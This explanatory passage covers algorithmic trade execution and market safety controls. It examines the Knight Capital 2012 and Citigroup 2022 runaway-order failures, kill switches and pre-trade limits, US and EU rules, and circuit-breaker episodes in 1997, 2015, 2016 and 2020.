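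Simulators that learn from real order flow have a different weakness, which is that they can exaggerate how quickly price impact grows with order size. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five neural networks trained to predict the next message in an order book. They inserted a series of 100 small orders, then repeated the test with those orders hidden from the network. The price moved further when the orders were not hidden, so the networks had learned to react to trading without being trained to do so. But impact grew with order size to a power of between 0.63 and 1.21, which is steeper than the 0.5 in the square-root law.

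The price also did not move back after the orders stopped, whereas in real markets impact typically fades to between half and two-thirds of its peak. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the short stretch of recent orders that the networks can use. In the Almgren–Chriss model, permanent impact costs the same however fast a trader sells, so if all impact were permanent, a risk-averse trader would sell everything at once. An algorithm trained in a simulator where the price does not recover could learn to do the same.

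Even a more realistic simulator needs careful calibration. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) describes one in which price impact partly fades, and reports that profits depended heavily on the execution settings.

A learned algorithm that usually saves money may still be unacceptable if it occasionally leaves a risk-reducing sale unfinished. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the algorithm with a standard schedule for the same order and reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average. It also calls for firm rules on completion, credit and price that the algorithm cannot trade off against lower costs.

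### Costs to other traders

Even a perfect solution to the Almgren–Chriss problem minimises only the seller's own costs. In the earlier example of two funds with the same holdings, fund A closed half its positions at prices averaging $1 worse than before, which cost it $0.4 million on 400,000 shares. Fund B lost $1.6 million and had to sell too. An execution model for fund A would include fund A's $0.4 million cost but not fund B's loss. If the price impact did not depend on how fast fund A sold, selling more slowly would only have delayed fund B's loss.

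Estimates of impact also come mostly from ordinary conditions. Almgren and colleagues excluded orders in shares with daily volatility above 12.5%, and they do not claim accuracy for orders larger than a few per cent of daily volume. The order of 6 May 2010 was about 1.5% of the day's E-mini volume, well within that range. Under the square-root law with Y equal to one, such an order moves the price by about an eighth of a day's normal volatility, or about 0.12% if the index typically moved by 1% a day. The E-mini fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. Other sellers contributed to that fall, but an algorithm relying on the law would have had no warning of it.

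Splitting orders also helps less when many traders sell at once, because it does not change the total they sell. Bucci and colleagues found that prices respond to the net total of large orders, regardless of how many traders place them. Suppose ten funds each sell 1% of a day's volume. With Y equal to one, each expects to lower the price by a tenth of the day's volatility. Together they sell 10% of the volume and lower the price by almost a third of the day's volatility, about three times what each fund planned for.

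Large orders in the same share often coincide, and *Order flow and price formation* (2021) suggests that this is mainly because institutions' strategies are similar. This makes it hard for a fund to learn its own impact from its records. If it sells 0.01% of a day's volume while others sell 4%, the price falls by about a fifth of the day's volatility, twenty times as much as its own order would cause. An algorithm that attributed the whole fall to its own selling would slow down for no benefit, because the others would keep selling.

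## Runaway orders at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

An execution algorithm has to track how much of an order it has filled. On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital failed to do so and sent millions of unintended orders. Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker typed a number into the wrong box and created a sell order more than 7,000 times too large. In both cases, the damage depended mainly on how many orders the firms' automatic checks blocked and how long people took to stop the rest.

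### Knight Capital's retired code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the fault to SMARS, an order router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had added up the shares bought or sold so that Power Peg would stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. The function would no longer stop when an order was complete, but this did no harm as long as nothing activated the old code.

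In the summer of 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. An order with the flag would start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

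From about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

The eighth server then filled the same customers' orders repeatedly. If a customer wants 500 shares, a working router might send five orders for 100 shares and stop. Without a counter, the router keeps sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

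In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and was short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Knight lost over $460 million, about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. That is roughly what one would expect if Knight bought at prices its own orders had pushed up and sold at prices they had pushed down, although the SEC does not break down the loss. The loss took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Eleven months after the trades, Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

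### The repair that spread the fault

As soon as the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account collected positions from several sources, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these came from. Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no rule on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading.

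In one attempt at a repair, the team went back to the previous version of the software, a common response when a fault appears just after an update. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The previous version contained Power Peg, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag that activated it, so all eight servers now had the same fault. If SMARS spread its orders evenly, the share of newly arriving flagged orders that set off Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them.

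If the team had disconnected SMARS first, a wrong diagnosis would not have added to the loss. Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes. The table shows estimated losses for earlier stops, under two assumptions about how the loss grew.

| Orders stopped after | Loss if it grew evenly | Loss under the square-root law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $1.5 million |
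| 5 minutes | $51 million | $17 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | $460 million | $460 million |

The second estimate is lower because, under the square-root law, the total cost is proportional to the quantity traded to the power of 1.5. Five minutes is a ninth of the time, and a ninth to the power of 1.5 is 1/27. Even by the first estimate, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $409 million. Both estimates assume that SMARS sent orders at a constant pace. The pace was probably slower before the repair spread the fault, in which case an early stop would have saved more.

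### Limits that were not connected to anything

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions appeared. The positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute that morning, and at that pace they would have passed the limit in less than a second. But exceeding the limit did not block any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

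A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, since the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight did limit each order's price to within 9.5% of the market price at the time SMARS received the order, but the limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as these 212 had. The SEC suggested a more direct check, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This would detect a sixth order for 100 shares when the customer had asked for only 500.

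Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live prices, which cost the firm almost $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup's 58 million units

On Monday 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The ordering system let traders enter either a sum of money or a number of units of a share index, and the trader entered 58 million as the number of units. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

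The trader did check the total, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets. But a data feed had failed, and the system had replaced the missing index price with −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, close enough to the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 8.56 a.m. a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard limits, which a trader cannot override, but most came from soft limits, whose warnings the trader could override all at once without reading them. One soft limit, of $100 million, applied to the whole basket, but because the data feed had failed, its warning showed only that the basket's value could not be found. The trader overrode the soft warnings, then clicked "OK" on a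 final box that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by hard limits before execution | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Free to trade until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

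An execution algorithm limited the damage because it was spreading the orders over the day. By the time the trader cancelled them at 9.10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times the amount the trader had meant to sell.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The drop lasted only a few minutes. The FCA says the sales "coincided" with the drop and does not estimate how much of it they caused. Given the timing, they probably caused much of it, but at its average pace Citigroup would have sold only about $500 million in those five minutes, so other traders probably deepened the fall by selling too or withdrawing their bids.

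Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it a further £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

### Why so many checks let the orders through

The hard limit on value was $2 billion per stock, so it stopped only the largest orders in the basket. The orders that passed averaged more than $600 million. Knight's orders had been too small for a size limit to catch, but neither firm had an automatic limit on the total.

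Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had applied a hard limit to the total value of a basket since May 2013, but the firm did not extend this control to Europe until eleven days after the incident, when it set the European limit at $4 billion. That limit would have blocked the $444 billion basket, but it would still let through a mistaken basket of $3 billion, more than twice what Citigroup sold that morning.

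A limit based on liquidity would have been more precise. Citigroup already blocked orders that traders sent straight to an exchange if they exceeded 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it had not applied this block to orders that went through its execution algorithms. The FCA found that the block would have stopped every order in the basket.

People watching the market were also slow to connect its fall with Citigroup. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. That desk was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching news services for the cause. A separate monitoring team's software had filtered out most of the suspension alerts. This second team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders and followed up four hours later.

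Frequent false alarms may have taught staff to dismiss warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a warning that turned out to be important, and explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data. Internal auditors complained that year that nobody checked whether traders had good reason to override soft limits. In three reports in 2020, they found that between 61% and 67% of the controls they tested were effective. The PRA had also criticised the firm's controls repeatedly since 2018.

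### Who can stop an order, and how fast

The two cases involve several layers of control, which differ in how fast they work and what they leave behind.

| Control | Who operates it | Speed | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | A program at the firm or its broker | Before the order reaches the market | Nothing, if it catches the order |
| Exposure cap | A program that adds up positions and outstanding orders | Usually within seconds | Positions up to the cap |
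| Alert | Whoever reads it | Minutes, or never | All trades made in the meantime |
| Firm's or broker's kill switch | Authorised staff, or an automatic trigger | Almost at once, after a decision to use it | Open positions and unfinished hedges |
| Exchange's kill switch | Exchange staff | Almost at once, after a decision to use it | The same, plus orders on other exchanges |

An exposure cap has to count orders the firm has sent but other traders have not yet filled, which Knight's position limits did not do. Suppose a firm with a cap of $10 million already holds $9 million of shares and sends five $1 million buy orders in quick succession. If the program counts only completed trades, all five orders can pass, and the firm ends up with $14 million of shares.

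The slowest part of using a kill switch is usually deciding to use it. In May 2021 a fault caused a Citigroup program to generate orders for a single stock at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed at 2.27 p.m. Citigroup's technicians first asked a trading desk for approval and then cancelled the original order by hand, which took until 2.45. By then the program had generated 1,066,493 orders, about 60% of them after the exchange noticed, assuming a steady rate of 600 a second.

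The fault arose when Citigroup switched off a check in one system because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the checks on duplicate orders, price and volume. Monitoring staff did not notice the fault because disabled checks do not send alerts. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them, which could have exposed such gaps.

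Stopping the orders can take time even after someone notices a problem. On 2 May 2022 the Citigroup trader saw at 9.07 that something was wrong, but it took several attempts to cancel the orders, and they were not cancelled until 9.10 and 30 seconds. At the average pace of the sale, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of shares in those three and a half minutes.

A broker can also block a client's orders, which helps if the client's own systems have failed. An exchange can cancel one firm's orders, but only on its own market, and Knight's router sent orders to several. Halting all trading because of a fault at one firm also stops every other firm from trading.

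### What the rules require

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011, a year before Knight's failure. It covers brokers that trade directly on US exchanges or give their customers access to them. Such a broker must have automatic controls that are "reasonably designed" to do two things:

- block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset limit on credit or capital;
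- block erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders whose price or size is out of line, whether individually or over a short period.

The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a system, although the rule does not mention a kill switch by name. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

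The EU's detailed requirements are in a regulation called RTS 6, which is more specific than the US rule. The UK has kept its own version. Under RTS 6, firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders, and the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must monitor their trading in real time and have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. Compliance staff must be in contact with people who can use the kill function. Systems must also withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

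*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, interprets these requirements. They apply even if a person approves each order, as long as a program sets the order's price, timing or quantity. A firm that uses another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. ESMA also recommends new tests after a firm changes its kill switch or retrains a machine-learning component, and warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For limits, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft ones, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

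### Do firms comply?

Recent reviews suggest that most firms have the required controls, but many do not set, test or supervise them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. At some, however, responsibility for the controls was unclear, compliance staff did not understand them well, or simulated tests covered too few market conditions. The regulator required formal assurances of improvement from two of the ten, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

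The fall in European share prices on 2 May 2022 prompted ESMA and national regulators to carry out a broader review in 2024. They found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust".

The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists faults that resemble those at Knight and Citigroup. FINRA found that some firms set unreasonably high limits and some exempted certain types of order from their price checks. Others ran several separate controls without considering a customer's total activity, or relied on an exchange's limits without understanding how they worked.

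FINRA also suggests comparing the price of each small order with the market price when the large order began, which shows the large order's cumulative impact. Suppose an algorithm's own sales lower the price by 1% at a time. A check that allows each order to be up to 5% below the latest price will never stop it, but a check that uses the starting price will stop it after about five steps. When staff release an order stopped by a soft limit, FINRA recommends that they record the reason and that a supervisor review it.

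These reviews do not show how often controls fail. FINRA does not report how many firms had each fault, and the FCA relied heavily on the firms' own assessments, although it also requested data and held meetings. Knight's experience is a reason to treat such assessments with caution. In 2011 its staff concluded that its controls satisfied the market access rule, mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

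### When stopping does harm

A kill switch cancels useful orders along with harmful ones. A bank that has sold $200 million of shares to a client, and has bought only half of them when somebody stops its program, is still exposed to a rise in the price of the rest.

Citigroup suffered a loss of this kind in May 2018, though the cause was an exchange's order limit rather than a kill switch. To transfer a client's holdings from another bank, it planned to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares in a company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff split up the purchase and resent an order for 2 million shares, but did not notice until after the closing auction that the sale had also failed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

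Whether to stop the program depends on whether the fault or the unfinished hedge would cost more. If the price of the $100 million of shares the bank still needs rises by 1% during a ten-minute pause, the bank loses $1 million. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so it would have gained by stopping even with many hedges unfinished. If a fault costs only a few hundred dollars a minute, it may be better to let the program finish its hedge first.

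Stopping a market maker creates a different problem, because its bids disappear when other traders may need them. Trading can usually continue without one firm, but in the Flash Crash many market makers paused together. A switch that reacts to price moves makes this more likely, since a large move will trigger it at many firms at once. A switch that reacts to the firm's own errors, such as a router sending more orders than customers' orders account for, lets competitors without the fault keep trading.

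Citigroup's case shows how hard it is to set a price trigger. One of its controls suspended an order once the stock's price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. The FCA criticised Citigroup for not reviewing the new threshold during the next two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight of the faulty orders, and the 5% threshold would have suspended more.

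A kill switch that stops only the faulty orders does less harm than one that stops everything. *RTS 6 Sept 2015* (2015), a draft of the EU rules, envisaged that firms could withdraw all of their orders or only some. To stop only the faulty orders, staff have to know which program sent them, and Knight's staff did not. When the source is unclear, staff can sensibly stop every system that might be responsible, then reconnect each one after clearing it.

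Another option is to keep blocking orders that increase a position while allowing those that reduce it. This requires a record of positions that does not depend on the faulty program. SMARS treated filled customer orders as unfilled, so it could not have identified which new orders would reduce Knight's risk.

After runaway orders stop, the firm must still close the positions they created. Knight was left with about $6.65 billion of unwanted long and short positions, and closing them meant trading again in stocks whose prices it had already moved. Trading slowly would have reduced the price impact, but Knight's losses had left it short of the capital that regulators require, so it could not safely wait long.

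## Trading halts in August 2015, January 2016 and March 2020

Unlike a kill switch, a circuit breaker stops trading for everyone, including people who want to buy. US exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after the 1987 crash and added pauses for individual shares after the Flash Crash. Halts in the United States in 2015 and 2020 and in China in 2016 tested such rules. The Chinese rule may well have added to the selling, and the regulator suspended it after four days. The US halts of 2020 ran smoothly, but it is much harder to show that they helped.

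### Halting the whole market

In October 1987, trading in parts of the market in effect stopped as systems failed and buyers withdrew. The Brady Commission argued that exchanges should plan their halts instead of relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The exchanges have revised their plan several times since. The table draws on the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges and FINRA wrote with advisers from six trading and investment firms.

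| Adopted | Fall from the previous day's close | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 or 400 points in the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | One hour or two hours |
| 1997 | 350 or 550 points in the Dow (then about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes or one hour |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% or 30% in the Dow | One hour, two hours or the rest of the day, with different rules in the afternoon |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

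The breaker first stopped trading on 27 October 1997. The Dow had risen so much by then that 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. Trading stopped at 2.36 p.m. and resumed at 3.06, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen another 200 points, reaching the second threshold. Because this happened in the last hour, the market closed for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were much too low. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that the market had run out of buyers. The gap between the thresholds was also small, which may have encouraged people to sell before the early close.

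The exchanges then raised the thresholds so far that the Flash Crash did not trigger the breaker, though the Dow fell by about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2.30 p.m. and the crash began at 2.32. Under the present rule, a fall of 7% or 13% before 3.25 p.m. can halt trading, at most once a day for each threshold. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

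### Limits for individual shares

Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which exchanges phased in from April 2013, combines a price limit with a pause. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. With a 5% band, shares that have averaged $25 can't trade below $23.75 or above $26.25.

Suppose the price falls until the lowest offer is exactly $23.75. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes on every market. The 15-second wait gives a brief gap in the order book time to fill without a halt. The price limit also prevents sales at stub quotes. A stop-loss order on a $40 share could no longer sell it for a cent, because the lowest permitted price would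 at first be $38.

The band moves with the average price, so it slows a lasting fall without preventing it. After a pause, trading restarts with a reopening auction. The listing exchange collects buy and sell orders, then looks for the price at which the most orders can trade. That price becomes the centre of the new band.

*“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a study by SEC staff economists, counted trading pauses over nearly four months. Trading paused in at least one of the larger shares on 18% of days, and in at least one of the smaller shares every day. Prices tended to return to their earlier band afterwards, which suggests that many pauses came from a temporary shortage of orders rather than from news. There were no fewer cancelled trades, a rough measure of obvious errors, than under the simpler pauses that Limit Up-Limit Down replaced.

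### Time to find buyers, or a reason to sell first

A halt can help mainly by giving potential buyers time to notice the low price and raise money, and by giving everyone time to check for bad news. In some falls, people sell mainly because they expect others to, which *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares to a bank run. The quantitative funds of August 2007 faced a similar problem, and a pause might have given them time to learn why prices were moving.

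A halt lowers the feedback gain, λ × b, if new bids deepen the order book and so reduce λ, the price impact of each share sold. It does not cancel sales that a rule requires, so a portfolio insurer that was behind on its selling when trading stopped would be just as far behind when trading resumed.

The main theoretical objection is that the prospect of a halt raises b, the number of shares that traders sell as the price falls, because anyone who needs to sell that day has a reason to do so before trading stops. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) showed that bringing sales forward in this way can make price moves larger. If this selling makes a halt more likely as the market nears the threshold, economists call this the magnet effect.

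Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive the effect without assuming any panic. Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about what shares will be worth at the end of the day. While the market is open, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares, and the price is an average of the two groups' valuations:

P = 1 / (w/A + (1 − w)/B)

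Here A is the price the shares would have if everyone were an optimist, B is the price if everyone were a pessimist, and w is the optimists' share of total wealth. If A is $100, B is $98 and the optimists hold 90% of the wealth, the price is about $99.80.

Now suppose a circuit breaker closes the market for the rest of the day. Optimists who have borrowed to buy shares can't sell them if bad news arrives during the closure, and might be unable to repay their loans. They therefore refuse to hold any shares bought with borrowed money through the closure. Somebody has to hold the shares they sell, so the price drops to $98, at which the pessimists are willing to put all their wealth into shares. It drops that far even though the pessimists have only a tenth of the wealth. The optimists know this in advance, so they start selling before the market reaches the threshold.

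In the paper's numerical example, the value of the shares fluctuates by 3% a day and a 5% fall closes the market. If the market closes a quarter of the way through the day, volatility just beforehand is about 6% a day, compared with at most 3.2% without a circuit breaker. If it closes three-quarters of the way through, volatility is lower, at 4.5%, because the optimists would be stuck for less time.

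The example probably overstates the effect of a 15-minute halt, which leaves borrowers exposed only briefly. The model also leaves out panic and poor information, the problems that halts are supposed to solve, so it can estimate the harm a breaker does but not whether that harm outweighs the benefits. It still implies that anyone who chooses a threshold using price records from before the breaker existed will underestimate how often it will stop trading. Those records don't include the breaker's own effect on prices, just as backtests miss a program's own price impact.

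### 24 August 2015

On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, US share prices fell steeply and largely recovered within minutes. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. It was down 7.8% by 9.35 and back above its opening price by 9.40. These figures come from a research note by SEC staff, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and whose shares trade on an exchange. Arbitrage by market makers normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of its basket.

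For this arbitrage, a market maker has to know what the basket is worth and be able to trade it. At 9.35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it listed, because its opening process was partly manual. Other venues were trading the shares that had not yet opened there, but their prices were less reliable. Market makers who could not value or hedge an ETF had good reason to withdraw their bids. In the opening minutes, the number of ETF shares in buy and sell orders near the market price was more than 90% below normal. Once a pause stopped trading in the ETF too, arbitrage could not bring its price back to the value of the basket.

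Late openings cannot be the whole explanation. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that a large ETF tracking the Nasdaq 100 also fell much further than the shares it held, although all Nasdaq-listed shares opened on time. The SEC staff also blamed heavy use of market orders.

Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, ranked 926 ETFs on each of several features and compared how often the top and bottom quarters paused. Pauses were 7 times as common among the ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume, and 5 times as common among those whose order books had thinned the most. They were 21 times as common among the ETFs that usually moved most closely with the S&P 500, probably because investors were using these to sell the US market as a whole. Neither an ETF's size nor the depth of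 its order book on ordinary mornings predicted whether it would pause.

The pauses also slowed the recovery. FactSet, a financial data company, notes that 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of the ETFs, allowed reopening auctions only at prices within a set range, or collar, around the last price. If an ETF had fallen from $50 to $30 while its basket was still worth $50, and each reopening could raise the price by at most 5%, getting back to $50 would take eleven reopenings, or 55 minutes with five-minute pauses. In practice, prices could also rise between pauses. Prices had fallen in larger steps because the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day.

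The market-wide breaker did not stop trading. Its trigger was the official S&P 500 index, which used prices only from each share's listing exchange. Until the New York Stock Exchange opened a share, the index counted it at Friday's closing price. The index therefore never fell more than 5.2%, although the same shares were down about 8% at up-to-date prices. A halt would not necessarily have been better, because if trading had stopped at 9.35, near the low, it would have resumed at 9.50, ten minutes after SPY recovered.

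The exchanges and the index's publisher changed several rules in response:

- The publisher began calculating the S&P 500 index from prices on all exchanges.
- Other markets may no longer resume trading a paused share after ten minutes. They must wait for the listing exchange to reopen it, unless that exchange has a technical fault (SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017)).
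- Exchanges publish the collar for each reopening auction and how often they have extended it (SEC, 2017).
- Since February 2020, the bands are no longer twice as wide at the opening.

Later evidence on collars is encouraging. In March 2020, some exchanges postponed an auction and widened the collar when buy and sell orders did not balance. ETFs on those exchanges were less likely to pause again after reopening than ETFs on Nasdaq, which did not yet use such collars.

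It is still unclear how wide the bands should be. In 2023 the exchanges proposed 5% bands for almost all exchange-traded products, including thinly traded ones that had 10% bands. They looked at past trades that the narrower bands would have blocked and found that more than 60% of the time the price had moved back towards its earlier level five and ten minutes later. In the remaining cases, a narrower band might have delayed a lasting price change. The SEC rejected the proposal in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Disapproving the Twenty-Third Amendment* (2024), finding that the exchanges had not shown that it met the legal standard.

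### China, 4 and 7 January 2016

After a turbulent 2015, China's securities regulator introduced a market-wide circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% fall in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The rule took effect on Monday 4 January 2016, and the index reached both thresholds that day. The first triggered a 15-minute halt, and the index reached the second after only seven more minutes of trading. On Thursday 7 January the index reached both again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

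The Chinese halts closely resembled those of October 1997. The table shows how much further prices had to fall after the first halt to reach the next threshold.

| | First threshold | Next threshold | Further fall needed | Effect of the next threshold | Time to reach it after reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.7% | Market closed for the day | 24 minutes |
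| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% | Market closed for the day | 7 minutes |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 6.5% | Another 15-minute halt | Not reached |

After the first halt on 4 January, Chinese investors who wanted to sell knew that one more small fall would close the market until the next day. Chen and colleagues model a similar situation, in which the market stays closed and borrowers are stuck with their shares. The rapid second fall fits their model but does not prove that the halt rule caused the fall. Investors may have had good reasons to think shares were worth less, in which case prices would have dropped by 7% anyway, perhaps more slowly.

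Hui Chen of MIT, quoted in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, recommends setting thresholds in proportion to a market's usual volatility. Chinese shares fluctuate more than US ones, so by this reasoning China needed wider thresholds than the United States, but it chose narrower ones.

### The United States, March 2020

In March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in eight trading days. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen by 7%.

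| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The mechanism worked as intended. The exchanges halted all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds on time, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The halts do not seem to have kept buyers away from the reopening auctions. On the three days when the halt came early, the combined volume in the opening and reopening auctions was about the same as in ordinary opening auctions in January.

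CME's futures market had no automatic link to the breaker, so staff stopped trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and over the four days traders bought and sold roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts during these delays.

E-mini futures also had their own limit, which prevented them from falling by more than 5% overnight. They reached it before the halts of 9, 12 and 16 March 2020, and on 24 August 2015. Investors could see that shares would open at least 5% down, but could not judge from the futures price whether to expect a halt at 7%. In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7%. It also changed the reopening time for futures after a market-wide halt to five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a recent price to use.

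The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility in the market". The evidence for this is limited, and the group consisted largely of the exchanges that run the breaker. Quoted prices did become steadier after trading resumed, but they usually do as the morning goes on. According to the summary of findings, volatility after the halts was near its January level. In the more detailed analysis, this was true only of exchange-traded products, while other shares were about as volatile as in the rest of that turbulent spring.

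Independent researchers have found mixed effects on liquidity. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and spreads increased immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume rose too, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, which is consistent with the halt giving buyers time to act. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. Its study also found wider spreads, according to Investment Executive. Buyers seem to have returned after the halts, although wider spreads made trading more expensive for a while.

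### Did traders rush to sell before the halts?

In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC pointed to reports of intense selling in China near the 7% threshold and suggested raising the first US threshold to 10%. After March 2020 the MWCB Working Group saw no need for that change. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell by 6.1% and then rebounded without reaching the 7% threshold. On 16 March it fell by 12.2% without reaching the second threshold, at 13%. A strong magnet effect should have pulled the index to the next threshold on both days.

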